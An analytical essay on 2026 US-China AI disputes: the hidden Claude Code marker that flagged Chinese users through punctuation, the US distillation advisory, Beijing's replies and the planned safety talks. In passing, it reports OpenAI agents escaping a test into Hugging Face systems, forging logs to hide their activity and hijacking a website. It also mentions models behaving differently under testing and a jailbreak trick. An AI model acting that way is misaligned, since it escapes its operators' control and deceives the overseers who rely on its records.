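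They also object that Claude Code can act without asking. It normally requests permission before changing a file or running a command, but a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions" turns these requests off. In March Anthropic added an automatic mode, in which a classifier judges how risky each action is and decides whether to allow it. According to the post, this mode became the default on 14 August. The objection to the setting is weak, since users have to choose an option whose name warns them against it. The objection to the new default is stronger, because many people never change default settings.

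The writers also criticize the American government, which they say should have been guarding the boundaries but kept giving way. They cite an executive order on advanced AI, writing that officials cut the period of government access before a model's release from 90 days to 30 and stressed that companies would take part voluntarily. They conclude that Anthropic met no resistance any time it overstepped.

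This gives a misleading picture of the company's relations with the government. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that in February Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon and demanded that it remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. A few days later Trump barred the company from federal contracts. The writers mention a disagreement with the Pentagon, but they present Anthropic's subsequent lobbying as a change of tactics and leave out Trump's ban. They also leave out the Commerce Department's 12 June order that Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) examined the restrictions three days later. Neither clash was about users' privacy, so the writers may be right that Washington did nothing on that narrower subject.

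### The "backdoor" in Claude Code

One charge comes from an official source, the National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry. On 8 July it warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in Claude Code. According to Reuters, the platform found that a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including a user's location and identity-related identifiers, to remote servers without consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic released between 2 April and 29 June.

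Some versions of Claude Code did contain the mechanism. When Claude Code sends a request to Anthropic's servers, it includes background text for the model, with a line that begins "Today's date is". The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* explains that the affected versions checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time and whether the request was passing through a web address that belonged to a Chinese company or AI lab. The software recorded the result by changing the date format and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's" with an almost identical character. The line still looked ordinary to users, but Anthropic could read the result from the punctuation.

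A Reddit user found this and posted about it. Anthropic had scrambled the relevant code so that a simple search of the program would not reveal it, and had not mentioned it in the release notes. According to the blog Agentpedia, the check ran only when someone connected through a custom gateway or reseller, and it compared the gateway's address with a list of roughly 147 domains and 11 keywords for AI labs. The software added nothing for people who connected to Anthropic directly.

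Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the feature was an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and was removing it. Anthropic confirmed to AFP that the code checked the time zone and the routing (*China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). It also pointed out that nobody in China was supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026). Anthropic had released the first affected version ten weeks before the American order of 12 June, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that the order may have prompted the code.

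The regulator was right that the code was hidden and that users had not agreed to it, but "backdoor" is the wrong word. A backdoor is normally a concealed way into a system, and this code only sent out a small signal, attached to a request the user was already making. The "location" was a yes or no about two time zones. The Reddit user still had good reason to be alarmed, because Claude Code can read a developer's files and run commands. When a company hides one function in such a tool, people have reason to wonder about others. Anthropic's point about unauthorised users doesn't answer that objection, because a company can ban customers and still owe them the truth about its software.

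Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July, citing the backdoor risk. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run nearly 28.8 million exchanges with its models, and Alibaba had not publicly responded.

Anthropic had already removed the code when Yuyuan Tantian took up the story. The outlet concedes that a company can delete a backdoor but says the real problem lies elsewhere. It presents the episode as an example of an American company secretly sorting users by location and describing this as protection.

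### "Safety boundaries" and the terms for talks

The second half of the post is about who decides which models are dangerous. It returns to an essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should control the AI supply chain and limit its adversaries' access to chips. It also cites Anthropic's federal lobbying, on which the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its $40 million gift to a group concerned with regulating AI risk. The post predicts that Anthropic will spend money from its coming stock market flotation in the same way, on what the post calls the power of definition, and argues that the company helps write the regulations it is subject to.

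The post then turns to the dialogue. It says, in Bloomberg's translation, that the United States wants to turn the boundaries it has drawn "into the default rules for the entire world", and that Chinese acceptance of American "control" would mean accepting "an order partly defined by American companies". This is the post's best-supported claim, though it omits the strongest evidence, Bessent's talk in May of exporting American rules.

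One of the terms, which the writers list at the end and call principles, is that the two countries must separate real threats from technological competition. The writers complain that Washington treats Chinese models as a threat because they are cheaper and more open. If one American company decides what counts as unsafe, they argue, its competitors will always be judged unsafe. They want a scientific definition acceptable to both countries, and a line "drawn jointly by all participating parties".

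The same passage contains an offer that Bloomberg did not report. Under this offer, the parties could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious damage, as long as nobody secretly interferes with normal research and business. *People's Daily* had mentioned risk only in general phrases in June, so this was a real step towards the subjects that Bessent and Singer wanted to discuss. To test together whether a model can break into a power grid's control system, for instance, the governments would have to agree on a method and show each other some of the results. The offer was vague, and the passage contains no explanation of how they might do that.

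Their other principle is that the United States must first show that its rules bind its own companies. Bloomberg summarised this as a demand that American companies be subject to "the same safety, disclosure and audit rules". The Chinese text is looser because it is phrased as questions: shouldn't Washington investigate its own companies before it asks China to restrict releases and disclose risks, and shouldn't those companies publish the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms" and accept third-party audits? "Identification mechanisms" almost certainly refers to the Claude Code marker. If so, the demand for disclosure was more about a few lines of abandoned code than about the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

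The article concludes that the two countries could have a substantive discussion only after that. It does not say that China should stay away until then, so officials could meet, discuss definitions and go home without breaching its terms. However, it warns earlier that negotiations will be meaningless unless the governments settle who defines the boundaries. The article also asks for no equivalent proof from Beijing and does not offer to open Chinese developers to outside auditors, which Washington could reasonably request in return.

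Bloomberg's translation has "security threats" in one place and "safety boundaries" in another, but the Chinese uses *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, each time. An English speaker might defend Washington by saying that it is worried about both safety and security and that these are different things. But state media are distinguishing *anquan* of any kind from ordinary competition.

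Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated account, wrote about Anthropic again on 19 September. According to Yicai's *3年13次修改用户隐私协议 Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026), the account had reviewed 13 revisions of Anthropic's privacy policy and claimed that the company could pass data to American intelligence agencies whenever it thought this necessary. It also said that Amodei, who had by then called for AI development to slow down, wanted to slow only the countries catching up. The foreign ministry had already made the dispute official by responding to Amodei on 14 September. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported that the ministry objected to his call for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities.

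### The unnamed op-ed

Some press reports on Beijing's reaction mention an unnamed op-ed that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with geopolitics. Several pieces from that summer fit the description to some degree, and it is unclear which one the reporters meant.

In the passages that Asia Times quotes from a 26 July commentary, the *Global Times* argues that Washington has given up hope of knocking China out in one blow and now wants to preserve its advantage for as long as possible. It predicts that China will earn its place in shaping AI's "norms, rules and standards of access". These passages are about rivalry and say little about safety, so they are a poor match for the claim that Washington confuses the two.

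China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), published on 7 August, is closer in tone but mostly about hypocrisy. It reports that American officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on 4 August to finalise a voluntary framework for AI governance, which would exempt Chinese open-weight models from government safety testing. The newspaper takes the exemption as an admission that American companies need Chinese models and want to distil them. It is also unusually frank about China's own weaknesses, including slow chip development and a coming shortage of good training data.

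If *China Daily* described the framework correctly, the exemption weakens Yuyuan Tantian's argument, because Washington was asking American companies to submit to tests that it did not require of their Chinese open-weight competitors. The tests were voluntary, so they fell well short of the audits in the post. But they applied to American companies first, and they don't suggest that Washington automatically treats a cheap Chinese model as a threat.

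The closest match in wording is *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy posted on 13 August. Dong Ting, a fellow at the center, accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but sees the problem as "the blending of technical and geopolitical narratives". Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls sound respectable.

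A reporter using "op-ed" loosely could have meant Yuyuan Tantian's post, which makes a similar accusation and attracted more attention abroad. Dong's article is more likely, judging by the wording.

Dong also proposes a practical way for rivals to cooperate without first building trust. American and Soviet negotiators used satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other, and Dong wants similar checks for AI. Independent testers would repeat each other's work, and software would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing its weights. Dong admits the difficulties, including that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The proposal is a better answer than the post's to how two governments could draw a line together, because neither would have to accept the other's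 word.

### How far the charge holds

Anthropic's own documents are better evidence for the charge of conflation than anything on GitHub. In September 2025 the company barred any customer more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or assist their intelligence services, and adds that these customers might use Claude "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Commercial competition is thus one of the stated reasons for a security policy. Because the rule depends on ownership, it also covers a Chinese supermarket chain's subsidiary in Singapore, whatever the subsidiary wants Claude for.

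Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further. The company published it on 14 May, the day Xi received Trump in Beijing. The paper describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies write the rules. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind and authoritarian governments help shape them. To reach the first, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against unauthorised distillation and a campaign to export American AI.

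Some of this is hard to describe as safety policy. In the future Anthropic prefers, Chinese AI companies do not compete for global market share "outside of a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic's reason is that a country whose data centres run the world's AI gains influence over its customers. That may be true, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The company also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A Chinese official could fairly read this as advice to win first and discuss safety afterwards.

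Chinese state media responded to the paper quickly. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), printed in Science and Technology Daily on 30 May, attributed the paper's recommendations to commercial fear. It cited an estimate that generating 50 million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure usage) costs two to three times as much with Anthropic as with OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek. The newsletter ChinAI, published outside China, also criticized the paper in a response titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

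China's exclusion from Mythos is the most practical of these grievances. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploited them. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Chinese users of Firefox benefit from those fixes, but a Chinese bank that runs Chinese software does not. On 4 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器* summarised the report and included a response from the White House spokesperson Liz Huston, who said that the administration was pursuing innovation to widen America's lead over the rest of the world. Her response supports the Chinese complaint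 that Washington confuses safety with rivalry.

InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a longer summary in Ukrainian, adds that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers. Officials were preparing options, including sanctions and listing on one of China's restricted-entity lists, in case Washington moved against Chinese developers. These options give some idea of what the "necessary measures" in the Commerce Ministry's July warning could be. The sources also said that Beijing wanted to keep the atmosphere fairly warm before Xi's visit, which helps explain why the harshest language in August came from an account that the government could disown.

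The American reply is that a rival's capabilities are themselves a security problem. Anthropic argues in its paper that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help, and could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. On this view, Yuyuan Tantian's distinction between threats and competition doesn't hold for frontier models, because the improvements that make a model better at programming for customers also make it better at hacking.

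Beijing's fear of Mythos supports that reply. The officials in Bloomberg's account were worried about what Americans might do with the model, so their concern was who controls it. If Mythos threatens China for that reason, an equally capable Chinese model threatens the United States. Even if the two governments agreed on a scientific test of hacking ability, each would still fear the other's model more than its own.

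Anthropic also argues that when competitors are level, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly. This argument does not depend on which government is worse. According to the paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test cited in the paper, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures come from a competitor's paper and an American agency, so Beijing would want to repeat the test, as Dong recommends. But they concern what the models do, which is the kind of evidence requested in the post.

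Washington has also restrained an American model. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said that as late as March nobody would have expected this of the Trump administration, and that Mythos changed the administration's mind. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut Anthropic off from its foreign users for 18 days, and critics blamed the company for inviting the order. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which Anthropic used words about risk, regulation or restrictions eight times as often as OpenAI. If the warnings were only a way to hurt competitors, they backfired badly. But the order also supports the Chinese case, because it restricted access by nationality rather than by intended use.

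Anthropic also isn't part of the American government, or typical of its industry. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the most isolated leader in AI, and it was the only frontier lab that declined to sign Nvidia's letter in defence of open models. Its 2028 paper is good evidence of what one influential company wants, but Bessent's remarks and Huston's statement are better evidence of Washington's aims, and they support the same conclusion.

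The evidence supports a narrower charge than the post makes. Americans have put commercial aims into policies they justify on security grounds, and the Chinese are entitled to object. But the security concern is real on both sides rather than a disguise, and it has no natural limit, since almost any advance in a general-purpose model has some military use. If Washington applied that reasoning fully, it could offer Beijing only permanent second place. The talks had better prospects on dangers that would hurt both countries regardless of who led, such as criminals with powerful models or an AI agent that escapes its operators' control.

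### Xiao Qian's complaint about both governments

A Chinese scholar made much the same suggestion in *Foreign Policy* on 31 August, the day after the post. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds contradictions in both governments' approaches. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress as a strategic threat and adding sanctions and export controls. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao places Alibaba's ban and the Chinese finding on Claude Code in the same cycle of escalation as American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, whereas Yuyuan Tantian had treated the finding as proof of American bad faith.

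Xiao suggests that the talks begin with misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, as Bessent had proposed in May. The governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure that neither should expose to AI-enabled attack, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. A technical working group could compare ways of testing models before release. Xiao also suggests that each side name a contact point for emergencies, which is cheaper and quicker to arrange than a full crisis hotline. The article mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

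Xiao briefly criticised Beijing, saying that China had consistently asked for substantive technical talks and complained when others politicised them, but had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives". Xiao thought this left the United States to shape many of the proposed agenda items and much of how the rest of the world saw the talks. Yuyuan Tantian had not set out a clear agenda or specific objectives the day before either. Its principles concern who should set the rules and what Washington must prove, and it mentions joint testing in only one sentence.

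## September: the US accusation and Beijing's two replies

On 4 September 2026, four days after Xiao faulted Beijing for not publishing an agenda, Reuters reported part of Washington's agenda. Two people briefed on the planning expected the AI dialogue in mid-September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the story, which The Jerusalem Post also ran as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A White House official told Reuters, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September."

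That denial covered only part of the month, and the sources had warned that the agenda and participants might change. On Monday 7 September, AFP asked China's foreign ministry to confirm the talks and say what China expected from them. Spokesperson Mao Ning's whole reply was "China and the U.S. maintain communication on AI", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026).

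### What Washington reportedly wanted

According to one of the sources, the United States wanted to work with China to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that might prevent such attacks, and it planned to bring up the distillation of American models. The source added that Washington was worried that a future Chinese model could be as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

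Recent incidents explain the interest in cyberattacks. OpenAI and outside researchers had just disclosed that the Hugging Face break-in, which Xiao had mentioned, involved nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models, and that the agents had forged logs to hide their activity. Reuters had also found that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Triolo told Reuters, "It is now or never," whereas in July he had expected little more than some agreed definitions from a first meeting.

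The self-policing proposal suited an administration that was urging the other G20 governments that week to take a hands-off approach to AI. It would also have spared each government from inspecting the other's companies. But OpenAI's agents weakened the case for self-policing, since Reuters described swarms that could act for months before any human noticed. Self-policing is also harder for a Chinese company that publishes its weights, because it can monitor only the people who use its own service.

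The plan to raise distillation was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the agenda. Washington was asking Chinese laboratories to exchange security information with the same American companies it accused them of stealing from.

Beijing had apparently still not chosen who would lead its side. The second source named Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's formal counterpart, as the likely leader, but thought Ding Xuexiang might go instead. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Sending him would have suggested that Beijing wanted more than another trade negotiation. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend. The two had met at a G20 innovation meeting in the United States that week, and Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot of theft six weeks earlier, called the conversation "great".

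### The joint advisory of 8 September

On Tuesday 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the accusation in much more detail. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies. Such advisories warn companies of a threat and recommend defences, but they impose no penalties.

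The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The table gives the main allegation against each company.

| Company | Period | American models distilled | Used to train or improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | R1 and V3 |
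| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and versions of GPT-5 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers do not offer their services in China, so the companies had to find another way to get access. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that pass requests on and hide who sent them. They also allege that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and spread their requests over many providers so that none could see the whole pattern. In some requests, the companies sought the models' reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning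 is more useful as training data than the answer alone because it teaches a new model how to approach a problem.

Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reported for AP that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations, but it still offered little proof. The agencies list models, skills and approximate dates, but they neither publish the records that would let an outsider check the list nor explain how they traced the requests to each company. *Global Times* quickly raised this objection in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), which said that the advisory "provided no evidence". Intelligence agencies often withhold evidence to protect their sources, but readers outside government then have to take the conclusions on trust.

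The dates are also a problem. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models it supposedly distilled to train them existed. DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, which could account for some of the later names. But the agencies say this distillation ended in "mid-2025", and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, nor Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. Most likely, someone merged several lists. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is careless, especially since the agencies discuss DeepSeek at greater length than any other company.

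The agencies endorsed Kratsios's July allegation against Moonshot, writing that the company extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. They do not say how much data it extracted or when, so the advisory does not settle the argument about the two models' release dates.

The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot support it. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's main training set contained 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than 0.1% of it. Such answers could still matter in the later stages of training, which use far less data. But Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have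 often found that training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly made their own model worse, so developers still have to work out which answers to use and how.

American officials had not settled how much distillation could achieve either. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Yet Chen and Li quote him warning at another event, which Breitbart reported the same day, that there would be "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". If distillation can never put China ahead, the danger he described must come from something else.

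### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies say twice that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but give no reason either time. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a review for security professionals, noted that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state directed them and presents the government's awareness as an inference.

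"Awareness" means only that Beijing knew about the distillation, not that it ordered it, paid for it or received the results. "Likely" limits the charge further, since American intelligence analysts use the word for odds of roughly 55 to 80 percent. It would have been strange if Chinese officials had known nothing by September, because Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly accused several of the companies in February. Still, the phrase turned a complaint about six businesses into one about the government that was due to discuss AI with Washington that month.

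In its announcement, which Intelligence Community News reprinted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA gives the security reason for involving the agencies. It argues that distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap with America without paying for the research, computing power and electricity, and that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. Anthropic reasoned the same way in its 2028 paper. The argument would apply equally to honest Chinese advances.

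The agencies asked American developers rather than the government to act, recommending that they look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. SecureWorld noted that developers would alter the answers without telling the account holder, and that legitimate heavy users might now wonder whether they were getting worse answers too. The advisory did not specify who would organise the sharing between rival companies or what legal protection they would have.

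### Mao Ning's answer

AFP asked the foreign ministry about the advisory on the afternoon of Wednesday 9 September. Mao replied that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, in almost the same words that Lin Jian had used on 23 July after the accusation against Moonshot. She went further than Lin by saying she hoped the American side would act on the presidents' common understandings and "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). She ended by saying the two countries, as major powers in AI, should step up cooperation.

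The ministry's own English transcript uses the word "false", while China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) has "unfounded accusations" and AP also chose "unfounded". "False" is the firmer denial, because an unfounded allegation merely lacks support. Mao added nothing to back it up. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that her reply did not address the allegations against particular companies, the account of how they routed their requests, or the shared subscriptions, and called it "a diplomatic answer to a technical document". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

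Just before the question on distillation, AFP asked Mao about Calif, an American security firm that had said the previous day that it had built an AI-assisted tool that could get into personal accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had fixed the flaw after Calif reported it. Mao said she was not familiar with the details and that China favoured preventing "the abuse and malicious use of AI". She did not use the case to criticise Washington, though the question gave her an easy opportunity, and she did not mention that AI-assisted hacking was reportedly on the agenda for the talks.

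### The Commerce Ministry on a "neutral" technique

China's Commerce Ministry replied later the same day in a longer, angrier and more specific statement. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, begins by rejecting the allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation as having no basis in fact or law. The ministry then calls distillation a neutral technical method that model developers use worldwide, and says the method can help developing countries share in the benefits of AI.

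The ministry had made both points in July, and they are in tension. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), and pointed out in its introduction that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The September statement reduces the tension a little because it denies only distillation on an industrial scale. A Chinese company could have distilled American models on a smaller scale without contradicting that denial.

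"Neutral" and "common" are accurate descriptions of the technique itself, and the American side agrees. The three agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". Anthropic has complained about it more than anyone, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes distillation as routine when laboratories apply it to their own models.

Calling distillation neutral does not answer the US agencies' objection, which was to how the companies got access and what they then did with it, not to the technique itself. The computation may be identical whether a developer distils its own model, an open-weight model whose licence permits it, or a closed model in breach of its terms of use.

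The ministry attacked the American terms of use but did not claim that the six companies had kept to them. It accused certain American companies of abusing their market position by imposing *bawang tiaokuan* ("overlord clauses"), such as broad geographic restrictions, and suggested that Washington was using the distillation charge to endorse them. That is a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's ownership rule, which covers Chinese-owned businesses wherever they operate. But the ministry concedes a good deal by using it as a defence, because it would not need to call the terms unfair if the companies had kept to them.

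The claim that the allegations have no legal basis is partly right. LawAI, an institute that studies law and artificial intelligence, argues that American trade secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation. It puts the law's outer limit at *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company sue over the mass collection of insurance quotes from its website. A distiller mostly receives the kind of answers that any legitimate user could get, and these are hard to describe as secret.

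LawAI adds that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain material such as a model's full private reasoning, but it found no evidence of this. The agencies now allege something close to that. According to SecureWorld, they accuse DeepSeek of getting models to set out their reasoning step by step despite their developers' restrictions. This may not change the legal position, because a model asked to explain itself can write a fresh explanation without revealing its hidden reasoning. A claim for breach of contract is also possible, but companies normally bring such claims themselves, so the ministry had some reason to object to the security agencies' involvement.

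### Evidence on Chinese companies

There is public evidence, apart from the advisory, that Chinese companies distilled American models. Just Security recounts that in February Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions. Lawfare adds that Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. All three compete with the companies they accused, but each can see its own traffic, and it would be risky to make a false public accusation with specific figures.

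Some evidence comes from China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed various models' instructions about their identity and asked them what they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The team ranked the models by how strongly it suspected distillation, and placed these two and GLM-4-Plus, from the company now called Z.AI, at or near the top. As with Bessent's "watermarks", text collected from the web could also explain such answers, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Jamestown also accepts that some of the distillation may not have been adversarial.

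Distillation also has an ordinary commercial motive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based on visits to Chinese laboratories, reports that one team tried buying training data from Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the money. A company that can't buy good data at home has a strong incentive to get it from a better model.

Together, this evidence makes it very likely that several of the six companies broke American firms' terms of use on a large scale. It does not show that distillation was the core of their strategy, still less that the Chinese government was involved.

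### Do American companies distil Chinese models?

In July the ministry had introduced its countercharge with "it is understood that". In September it attributed the charge to American companies' own research reports, which it said disclosed their extensive distillation of Chinese models, but it still named no company or report. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) mistranslated the sentence to say that "some U.S. enterprises" had disclosed distilling "a large number of Chinese models". In the Chinese, *daliang* ("in large quantities") describes the amount of distilling, not the number of models. Chen and Li's support for the claim in *Global Times* is circular, because they cite the ministry's own July statement.

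The ministry gave no example, but the claim is true. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models on reasoning examples it had generated with DeepSeek-R1, according to its 2025 technical report on the models. Nvidia did this openly, and DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation.

The charge of a double standard mostly fails because of that permission. Nvidia did not need false accounts or intermediaries to use R1. The ministry effectively acknowledges the difference when it says that China encourages openness and makes its open-source models available to American companies. The ministry would have a good case if an American laboratory had secretly harvested a closed Chinese model in breach of its terms, but it did not allege that. Its argument from openness would weaken if Beijing adopted the limits on foreign access to China's best models that Reuters described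 in July.

The Chinese complaint is stronger on one small point than the ministry seems to have realised. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could download it and train on its answers, much as Nvidia had done with R1. By including it, the agencies weakened their own distinction between legitimate distillation and theft. It is one of 18 entries, and removing it would not affect the allegation about Claude.

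### "A monopoly on computing power"

The ministry's third argument is that Washington is using the fight against distillation as a pretext for monopoly, tying the interests of a few companies to national security and keeping computing power and data for America. It also complains that the American executive and legislature have repeatedly threatened sanctions since the start of the year, which the record supports. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists the White House memorandum in April and bills advancing in both the House and the Senate. The threats against Moonshot followed in July.

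Computing power is relevant to the argument about copying because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and distillation is partly a way of managing with fewer of them. The NSA's announcement lists computing power among the costs that Chinese companies avoid. If Washington stopped the distillation and kept the chip controls, Chinese developers would lose a substitute for the chips they cannot buy. American officials would reply that the controls are meant to have this effect.

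"Monopoly" is harder to defend. The American companies in the advisory compete with each other, and they disagree about distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) made that disagreement its headline the day after the ministry's statement. The administration had also treated distillation and open models as separate issues. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it defended open-weight development in July while accusing Moonshot, a position that might let it punish particular companies without broadly restricting the models that American businesses use. Chen and Li's article, which repeated the charge, also reported that Chinese models had been used more than American ones on OpenRouter for 19 weeks in a row.

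The ministry missed a better argument, based on competition law. The Fudan analysis records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint mechanism against distillation, and the advisory encouraged rival companies to share more intelligence about customers. Competition authorities normally take an interest when the leading sellers in a market coordinate on which customers to refuse, whatever those customers have done.

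### The offer of "constructive and professional" talks

After four paragraphs of accusation, the ministry recalled that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue and said China was willing to engage in "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. The July statement had only urged Washington to strengthen "dialogue and communication" on AI. This time the ministry referred directly to the planned government talks and said China would take part, which neither Lin in July nor Mao that afternoon had done.

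"Professional" is *zhuanye* in Chinese, a word that suggests specialists and technical competence. It matches what Reuters' source said in July, that China wanted technical discussion instead of political talks. The ministry also wrote that the industry was in a period of recurring risks, which the two countries should manage through dialogue. That is closer to Washington's concerns than the language about development that Beijing preferred in the spring.

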